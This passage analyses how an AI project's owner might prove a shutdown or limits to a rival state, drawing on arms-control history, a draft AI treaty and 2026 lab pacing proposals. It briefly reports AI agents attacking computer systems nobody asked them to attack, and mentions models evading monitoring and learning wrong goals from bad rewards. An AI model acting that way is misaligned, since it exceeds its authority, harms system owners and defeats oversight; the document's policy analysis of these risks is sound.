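If a project is supposed to be over, inspectors don't have to work out what its computers are for. If its data center still draws 150 megawatts, the owner has broken the promise, whatever the chips are doing. But this holds only if the owner has to switch off everything that could do the forbidden work. Many large data centers also serve paying customers, and if the owner closed its superintelligence project but kept those sites running, inspectors would again have to work out what the computers were for. Inspectors also can't tell from a closed site whether the work continues at another.

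A shutdown takes away what a threatening owner most wants, so few threatening owners should accept one. In the example, 5% of them accept, compared with 50% of harmless owners. A shutdown would still reassure the rival if many more threatening owners accepted, because the rival's belief that the owner is threatening stays below its threshold of 0.25 until about 39% of them do. However, an owner with a second project at a hidden site, or a copy of a finished model, loses much less by closing the first project. If many threatening owners had such a backup, the share who accept could plausibly reach 39%.

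Dismantled equipment also takes time to replace, though how long depends on what the owner can still buy. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain for AI chips. An owner that can still import chips only has to rebuild the data center, which takes one to four years for the largest sites. Powering the chips down instead would be easy to check, since the rival wouldn't have to find out where any parts went, but the owner could quickly undo it.

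### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The closest historical case of a rival holding out for dismantlement is a dispute over a Soviet radar. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could have helped guide a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. The Soviet Union needed about five to seven years to build such a radar, far longer than to produce the interceptors, so American officials watched for radars as an early sign of a banned defense.

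In July 1983 American intelligence found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, trace the dispute that followed. Soviet officials at first said that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But its face pointed toward the horizon instead of the sky, and even American critics of President Reagan's policy found the explanation unconvincing. Moscow then made a series of offers:

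- From October 1985, it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain.
- In 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to dismantle the equipment if both sides agreed not to withdraw from the treaty.
- In September 1988, he proposed turning the site into an international center for peaceful space research and inviting American scientists.
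- In September 1989, he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was a clear violation.

The United States insisted that nothing remain of the two main buildings except their foundations. The earlier offers would have left a half-built radar or its empty buildings, which the Soviet Union could have finished or refitted much faster than it could have started again. The Reagan administration also worried about precedent, holding that even a militarily minor violation could encourage worse ones if nobody responded.

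The two governments never agreed on what the radar was for. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main purpose was to detect and track ballistic missiles, filling the last gap in Soviet early warning, but Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing a missile defense. Three members of Congress visited in 1987 and judged the radar poorly suited to either missile defense or space tracking. Former Soviet officials later said that they had wanted to avoid the cost of building on permafrost at a legal site farther north, and had expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality. The dispute over the radar's purpose mattered much less once Moscow agreed to tear it down.

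Koch and colleagues credit the outcome to steady American pressure and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. He also wanted to cut military spending. American threats probably mattered less. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing.

Demolition was slow. It had not begun by February 1990, and three years later the taller building had only been cut from 19 stories to five. By then the United States had softened its demand. In April 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory. It had refused to let the radar become a space center in 1988, when the radar was still intact and it feared the Soviet Union more than it later feared Russia.

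Krasnoyarsk shows that a rival may reject a pause or a conversion. But the radar broke a treaty, which gave the United States a legal reason to demand its removal, and the United States was not threatening to bomb it. The Soviet Union also could not have kept a copy of the radar or rebuilt it in secret, as a state might with an AI system. Demolition therefore might not satisfy a rival that feared an AI project.

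### South Africa's late disclosure

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and parts of a seventh. In November 1989, its government decided to end the program, and the following February it ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. By that September, workers had melted down all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons program and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. IAEA inspectors started work in November.

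South Africa's first declaration to inspectors listed its uranium but did not mention its nuclear weapons program, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. On March 17, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the program's documents destroyed. Workers finished on March 23, and the next day he told parliament that South Africa had built bombs.

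The inspectors therefore had to check the history of weapons that no longer existed, with most of the paperwork gone. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they did it. In 1992 they had found apparent discrepancies in the quantities of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, at the enrichment plants. They went through thousands of operating records from the plant that had made the bomb material, including those from periods when it was shut down. By September 1993 they had concluded that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared, which made a secret stock unlikely.

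They also compared the numbers on surviving weapon parts with logbooks from when the weapons were built. In the Kalahari Desert, they watched workers fill two shafts meant for nuclear tests with sand and concrete. Some gaps remained because South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium in its experimental devices, or of how it took apart the first device, which it had built for a demonstration test.

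The inspectors' definition of destruction would also suit an AI project. A part counted as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognize what it had been for, or if restoring it would take longer or cost more than making a new one. By this definition, an AI chip would count as destroyed if it were ground to powder, but not if its owner had only pulled it from its rack and stored it.

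*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley 2023) is an account by the American weapons engineer on the IAEA team in South Africa. Investigating the bombs themselves took only about 30 person-days in the field, while accounting for the uranium took hundreds. The team understood the program within six months, but the IAEA did not finish verifying South Africa's first declaration until 1995, and it kept a special watch on the old weapons sites until 2004. It formally concluded only in 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

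In February 1995, a British member of Parliament still asked the government to request an investigation into whether South Africa had hidden finished warheads from the inspectors, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. The government replied that the IAEA had confirmed South Africa's status in 1993 and that it had no plans to ask again.

South Africa succeeded largely because it cooperated. It granted every request for access except on two subjects both sides had agreed to leave out, its foreign suppliers and its military delivery systems. Other governments also trusted its motives and let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection. Iraq had also destroyed weapons and records in secret, but it spent years obstructing inspectors.

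Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analyzed it thoroughly. In the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own files on its inspectors' daily work in South Africa. Some were found in 2008 and then shredded. If a government questioned South Africa's account today, the IAEA would struggle to show how its inspectors had reached their conclusions.

### Libya's handover

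Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Kelley describes the program as failing and thinks the invasion of Iraq that year pushed Libya to abandon it. Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but they were surprised to learn that Libya had drawings and instructions for building a bomb.

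The IAEA had the expertise to trace Libya's uranium and centrifuges but largely lacked weapons experts. Two inspectors from nuclear-armed states, both with security clearances, studied the bomb documents and then searched Libya for the means to build the bomb described in them. The weapons inspections took about a year. The United States removed equipment and nuclear material from the country, including a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019) notes that Libya's centrifuges went to the United States in 2004 and that the IAEA verified the end of the weapons program.

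Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversible disarmament requires both verification and something that stops a country from changing course. Shipping Libya's equipment abroad helped with both, because the United States could count the centrifuges itself and Libya could not switch them back on. South Africa kept its uranium at home, so other governments had to rely on continuing inspections and its good intentions.

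Even so, international inspectors did not find everything. In 2003 Libya had also promised to give up its chemical weapons, and it declared a stockpile to them. After rebels overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011, the new government disclosed artillery shells filled with mustard agent that Gaddafi's government had never declared.

Gaddafi's fall also changed how other governments saw the bargain. When his forces attacked rebels early in 2011, a coalition that included the United States and Britain began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Iran's position with that of Gaddafi, who had shipped his nuclear equipment to the West.

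Both governments wanted to justify their own programs, and the coalition was responding to a civil war rather than to Libya's old weapons program. That program was failing and might not have produced a bomb by 2011 even if Gaddafi had kept it. Still, the two governments' suspicion is reasonable, because a rival has a commitment problem too. It can promise to leave the owner alone after a shutdown, then attack years later over something else.

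This fear makes a shutdown less informative. Suppose it made harmless owners so reluctant that only 5% of them accepted a shutdown, the same share as threatening owners. The rival would then learn nothing about an owner's intentions from its acceptance, and the rival's belief would stay at 0.30 unless inspectors could show that the project was gone.

### The 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for an internationally supervised halt to the most advanced AI development. Written by researchers at MIRI, it sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The researchers acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty, so they also suggest reaching it in stages.

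Within 120 days, each country would place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site open to inspectors. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep running existing AI models on declared chips, but the draft limits new training by total operations. The table shows how quickly different clusters could reach those limits if their chips ran at half their top 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, and shared the work perfectly.

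| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to a week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve | A week to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| Over 10^24 | Banned | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

The upper limit is about a hundredth the size of today's largest runs. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations.

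Sixteen undeclared chips could do little harm under these limits, but a declared cluster of 100,000 could break the main limit in an afternoon, so monthly visits would be useless. Scher and colleagues want continuous checks by inspectors, cameras, and power and network sensors. The draft provides for shutdown as a fallback at individual sites. If the checks could not rule out forbidden work at a site, the owner would have to power off the chips, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

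Scher and colleagues, who advocate a halt, considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the treaty might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided that this delay was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI, because they think inspectors could track the chips and check their use. But if the chips survive, a government that abandons the treaty can start training almost at once. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier for other countries to disable, and the draft treaty permits sabotage and military action as a last resort.

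Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected hidden site within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting each government spy on the other to check compliance and by giving both all the monitoring data.

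### What survives a shutdown

An owner that shuts down its last data center may still have a finished model on a portable drive and enough chips to run it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had openly released many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the released models, and aim only to prevent further large-scale training.

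This compromise works only if the existing models are not dangerous to run. If one were, inspectors would have to police what the remaining chips were running, which is harder and more intrusive than checking for new training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. That is harder to assume now that AI agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. If a shutdown comes after a model can do the research itself, it may not remove the rival's main fear.

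The staff would also keep their knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. They suggest interviewing these people, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in some organizations. Governments could also pay them to do other work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research jobs so that they would not sell their skills. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

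Better methods would weaken the limits even if no one cheated. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a result that now takes 10^26 operations would fall within the treaty's limit after about four years. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient to train or more capable. If an owner dismantled its data center but its researchers kept publishing, their work would make any later restart easier for the owner and everyone else.

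Undeclared chips are the remaining worry, since outsiders struggle to find sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. An owner could divide 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, each small enough to escape the declaration rule. The draft forbids splitting clusters for this purpose or rotating chips among sites, but inspectors would still have to discover that the groups belonged together.

### Why an owner may not want to stop alone

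Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. An owner that shuts down alone could therefore avoid a preventive attack, but its rival could still go on to build what both had feared.

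Even a harmless owner might keep a stored model and some undeclared chips as insurance. In the worked example, 15 threatening and 350 harmless owners accepted a shutdown. If all 15 threatening owners and 140 of the harmless ones kept such a reserve, about nine in ten reserves would belong to harmless owners. A rival that treated every discovered reserve as proof of bad intentions would usually be wrong, but a harmless owner could hardly count on the rival to recognize this.

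The rival can also guess that an owner that stops alone will want to restart once it falls behind. The shutdown is more believable if the rival stops too, because the owner then has less reason to keep a reserve or restart. Each side still has to show the other that it has stopped.

### Planning the proof

A shutdown makes it easier for the owner to provide proof, but without that proof it can still fail, especially if the rival is already convinced of the threat. In the worked example, a rival that initially put the probability of a threat at 0.95 still put it at 0.66 after a shutdown. A search that found nothing would then prevent an attack only if it had at least an 82% chance of finding any hidden site, compared with 98% after the partial measure.

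The owner should therefore start preparing the evidence before dismantling anything. It should save purchase records, chip serial numbers, staff lists and logs of what the chips have done, and let inspectors compare these with the equipment while it is still in place. Scher and colleagues would keep counting a broken or surplus chip as working until its destruction had been overseen by inspectors and recorded in a certificate.

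South Africa's most important records were its uranium plant's operating records, which let inspectors work out how much bomb material could be missing even though the bombs were gone. An AI owner could keep its power and chip-use records, which would show how much training its sites could have done. If the declared models account for nearly all of that training, the owner had little computing capacity left to train a large secret one.

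Some of the evidence will be dangerous to keep. The IAEA team asked South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings and parts that could help someone build a bomb, but to keep its archive records for another three months in case questions came up. Similarly, the owner of an AI project could let inspectors confirm which models exist before it deletes the weights. It should keep the production records much longer than three months, because other governments may still have questions years later.

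## Limits short of shutdown that a rival might accept

The pessimist says only a proven shutdown would convince a rival, but a shutdown means the owner loses its project. A single limit that prevented an attack while letting the work continue would prove the pessimist wrong. Most of the measures considered so far would make a project smaller, slower or easier to watch. An owner could also try to limit what it will do if the project succeeds. Patell and Guest call this restraint. In their version, the United States would commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could.

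### Four kinds of costly signal

A promise that requires no sacrifice gives a rival very little information, because a threatening owner would make it too. A costly signal is an action that is informative because a dangerous actor would find it harder to take than a harmless one would. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's list of four kinds, which differ in when the owner bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

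| Kind | When the owner pays | Example from ordinary diplomacy or war | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public commitment that voters and allies would punish a leader for breaking | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Scrapping chips |
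| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Paying for permanent inspections |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it acts as it signaled | Building bomb shelters, which cut a state's losses if it fights | Leaving valuable assets with a third party, which returns them if the owner keeps its word |

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs, such as scrapping chips, are a poor way to show restraint, because a threatening owner has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a harmless one does. Suppose either kind of owner would lose 20 in an attack, and a threatening owner also expects to gain 60 by dominating the rival if it isn't attacked. A harmless owner would sacrifice up to 20 to prevent the attack, while a threatening owner would sacrifice up to 80. If the rival demanded a sacrifice of 50, only threatening owners would agree.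 Installment costs have the same flaw.

This argument assumes that the sacrifice doesn't change the owner's path to a decisive strategic advantage. If the owner scrapped most of its chips, the rival would also gain time. A threatening owner that refused a shutdown might still pay a very large fine.

Tying hands works differently. In Patell and Guest's basic model, both kinds of owner make the promise, and both keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival never finds out which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to. (In a variant of the model, the penalty can also expose threatening owners, but only if they would rather fight an early war than hold an advantage they could not use.)

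With the invented numbers, the penalty would have to be at least 60. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and foreign governments could do little to a country that had grown more powerful than they were. Some penalty would remain, because a country might rather prosper with its reputation intact than rule as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest think it is probably too small to make a promise believable by itself.

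### When power and leaders change

Patell and Guest describe two ways AI worsens the commitment problem, which they call the power shift and type shift problems. The power shift weakens penalties. For example, a fine of $100 billion might restrain a government today but mean little once AI had made its economy many times larger.

In a type shift, a harmless owner becomes a threatening one. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change, p, is greater than c/V, where c is the rival's loss from attacking and V is its loss if the owner dominates it. With the earlier losses of 20 and 100, the threshold is 0.20. (It was 0.25 in the worked example because attacks there sometimes failed.)

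Suppose the rival is certain that the owner's present leaders are harmless, but sees a 5% chance each year that they will change their minds or lose power to people who are not. The chance of a change is 19% over four years and 23% over five. If the highest risk the rival will accept lies between those figures, it would tolerate a project four years from success but attack one five years away. Slowing the project down could therefore make an attack more likely, unless the rival can use the extra time to watch for a change and respond. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy would help, because talks give the rival fresh evidence about the owner's leaders.

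They also suggest several steps the United States could take without new technology. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint to the posts that oversee secret weapons programs. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand to be consulted before a first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents delay telling it about covert action. The wording would matter, because one past bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick first strike by AI-designed weapons.

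Each step is weak, but Patell and Guest think several together might be enough. In the worked example, a measure that 90% of threatening owners accepted left the rival's belief at 0.278. If a tenth of the remaining threatening owners refused each of three such measures, 219 of the 300 would accept all three, and the rival's belief would be 0.24, just below its threshold of 0.25. But an owner willing to fake one of these measures may be willing to fake them all. Some measures could also backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to expect such weapons soon.

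### Making domination impossible

A rival would not need to trust the owner's intentions if the owner had made itself unable to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. For example, an owner might build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or systems that have them but refuse to use them against another country, whoever gives the order.

Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably. Even if the owner managed it, the rival would have to check that the systems it knew about had these limits and that the owner had no other systems. A system that refused to design weapons might still do research that led to them, or help build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation to pass the limits on to the next, but warn that this could make mistakes in an AI's goals much harder to correct.

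Their other proposals are even more speculative:

- **Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace. Such weapons would have to make up most of the owner's arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool their sensors.
- **Automatic degradation** would destroy or lock some of the owner's assets if it struck first, for example by cutting power to its military data centers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a political version. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic switch in a data center could do a lot of damage if a false alarm set it off.
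- **Escrow** would put some of the owner's assets in the hands of a third party, which would keep them if the owner broke its promise.

Escrow is the closest of the three to a partial measure. The owner could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them. The owner never needs the chips back, so it can't wait for their return and then break its promise. But the threat of losing them would deter an owner from seeking domination only if the loss were at least as great as the expected gain, and chips may be cheap for a state with powerful AI. The owner might also retake them by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

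Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should.

### How much an unsure rival needs

Patell and Guest concede that none of this would completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they argue that real governments are much less sure, so a modest improvement in how they see American intentions may be enough, as in the earlier example, where the danger fell from one in eight to one in twenty.

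The promise may not have to last forever either, because a rival might expect to catch up or gain some other strategic advantage later. In the type shift example, suppose the owner will gain its advantage in two years and lose it two years after that. The promise then has to last only four years, and the chance of a harmful change is 19%. If the rival also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the advantage is possible at all, the danger falls below 10%, which is half the level at which it would attack.

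This is a good argument against the word "only" in the pessimist's conclusion, but it depends on the rival's doubts, which may not last. As an owner's AI improves, a rival will probably become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that the owner is close to it. An owner that waits until then to offer a limit will have to offer a much stronger one.

### Holding back together

Patell and Guest mostly consider what one state can do alone. In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (RAND, 2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon examine when two rivals could both refrain from racing to AGI.

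The game has two stages. First, each state decides how much more closely to oversee its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with the arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

Oversight comes first because a government has to know what its own companies are doing before it can prove to anyone else that they are complying. RAND recommends registries of computing power, licenses, audits of data centers and incident reports. Both states need to be able to prove compliance, so whether an arrangement is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. RAND therefore suggests that a state might help pay for its rival's oversight. Two states that would both prefer restraint can still fail to achieve it if one doubts that the other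 will ever make its conduct visible.

Fear of a catastrophe also helps, because a state that expects to suffer from an AI disaster has less reason to cheat in ways that could cause one. But RAND finds that this fear won't stop a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first, so the other side still has to be able to detect the cheating.

The risk of detection deters cheating less as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish a state that is caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 10 a year to each state until AGI arrives, and a secret project is worth 20 to a state that cheats. If the other side discovers the project, restraint ends and the cheating state loses its benefits for the remaining years. The last column adds a penalty of 30, imposed after AGI arrives, for a state caught cheating.

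| Years until AGI | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Chance needed with the later penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 15% |
| 4 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | Detection alone cannot deter | 50% |

RAND also concludes that, as AGI gets close, the only penalties that may still deter cheating are those tied to what happens after AGI. It advises states to design these measures early, while the ordinary threat of punishment can still back them up. Escrow might serve this purpose, but the power shift problem applies here too, since a state that gained a decisive advantage by cheating could refuse to accept the penalty.

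In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026), also at RAND, first treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each state does best by sabotaging the other. Sytsma and Moon's game repeats, so their players have something to lose by cheating. If both governments believe that only a year or two remains in the race, their situation starts to resemble Root's one-time game.

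### Calls to slow down

People at AI companies proposed limits of their own in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He thought AI was starting to build its own successors, and he worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

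Amodei wants companies to start by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that limiting the pace does not mean halting training.

These limits are mainly meant to keep AI under human control, but a foreign government may still treat a company's limit as a sign of what the company's country intends. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as part of American state power.

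Neither government embraced the plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," while Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, recommended working with China on AI safety while keeping American export controls on chips, which Beijing could see as a slowdown that preserves the American lead. The two governments did take steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help prevent a misunderstanding but would not limit either country's projects.

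Amodei's second essay also set out principles for a law, including a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Anthropic said that, in the meantime, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop its successors. It also said it had delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, to January.

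Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training begin. The article accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic also reported a delay to investors in a legal filing, where a false statement would be risky. It is also skeptical of the 14-day wait, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies. An evaluator inside the company might be able to check both claims, but a Chinese official would then have to trust an American evaluator.

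A rival would also have noticed that Anthropic was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited METR in and shown it sensitive data, but redacted much of the published report, partly so that competitors could not copy what it was doing. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If an invited American nonprofit can't publish its evidence, a foreign government will probably see even less of it.

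The same article notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In Sytsma and Moon's terms, the United States has built little of the domestic oversight it would need to prove anything to China.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. They write that shared limits are meant to solve a problem OpenAI faced in September, when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, putting itself at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs were being as careful.

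They propose to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct one each time. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI uses the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

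In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" initiative. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

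| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals.

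According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A rival that relied on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a developer splits words into fragments, so figures from two labs are hard to compare. Diario TI adds that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

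Measuring perplexity does have an advantage over counting chips. If a developer finds a way to train a better base model with the same hardware, the model's perplexity should fall, while the chip count stays the same. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed most of them, though the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is a hundred times lower.

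Kaplan would rather combine several checks: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, resident auditors, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. A rival would learn much more from these than from a single number. But almost all of them require someone to work inside the company, and an auditor with enough access to confirm compliance may also learn secrets.

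### Limits that outsiders can see

Some proposals avoid this problem by limiting things that are already public. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests agreeing on a slower schedule for new generations of models, because anyone can see release dates. It argues that Chinese labs might accept a slowdown that let them catch up. When the Soviet Union began arms talks with the United States, it was slightly behind in missiles and preferred a freeze that kept it slightly behind to a race it could lose badly. But release dates don't reveal the work rivals fear, which happens before a release. A project's owner could keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one while still following the agreed schedule.

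The blog Continuations proposes a coarse limit on new computing capacity instead, on the theory that self-improving AI needs huge additions of hardware. Satellites could detect most violations while the new data centers were being built. But the owner would keep its existing chips, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year. The limit would most reassure a rival that thinks the owner still needs several more large data centers to develop dangerous AI.

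Proposals also differ on whether more intrusive limits have to wait for new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* puts more weight on technical tools that would let each side check the other without trusting it. Auditors could start sooner but would see more of what the owner wants to hide, so the choice depends partly on whether a government worries more about spying or delay.

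### Four questions for any package

An owner can test a proposed limit, or a package of them, by asking four things.

1. Can the rival see it? The rival needs evidence from its own satellites, spies or inspectors, or from someone it trusts. The owner's word does not count.
2. Would a threatening owner refuse it? If both kinds of owner would accept, the limit says nothing about intentions, however much it costs.
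3. How long would reversal take? What matters is breakout time. A rule that tells companies to wait 90 days does not give the rival 90 days, because an owner that breaks the rule can start at once.
4. Does the rival accept the same limit? If it doesn't, even a harmless owner may refuse, or agree and keep a secret reserve.

The table applies these questions to the limits described above. The answers are judgments, and most would change with the details of an agreement.

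| Limit | Can the rival see it? | Would a threatening owner refuse? | How long would reversal take? | Does the rival accept the same limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | No | No | No time at all | No |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Only with auditors it trusts | Probably not | No time at all | Not so far |
| A cap on perplexity | Only with access to the base model | Probably not, since reinforcement learning could go on | As long as a new pretraining run | Not so far |
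| Slower public releases | Yes | No | No time at all | Possibly, if it is behind |
| A freeze on new data centers | Mostly | Some would | A year or more for the largest sites | Possibly, if it can live with the gap |
| Chips held in a neutral country | Yes, for those chips | Some would, if the stake were large enough | As long as it takes to replace the chips | Only if it places chips there too |

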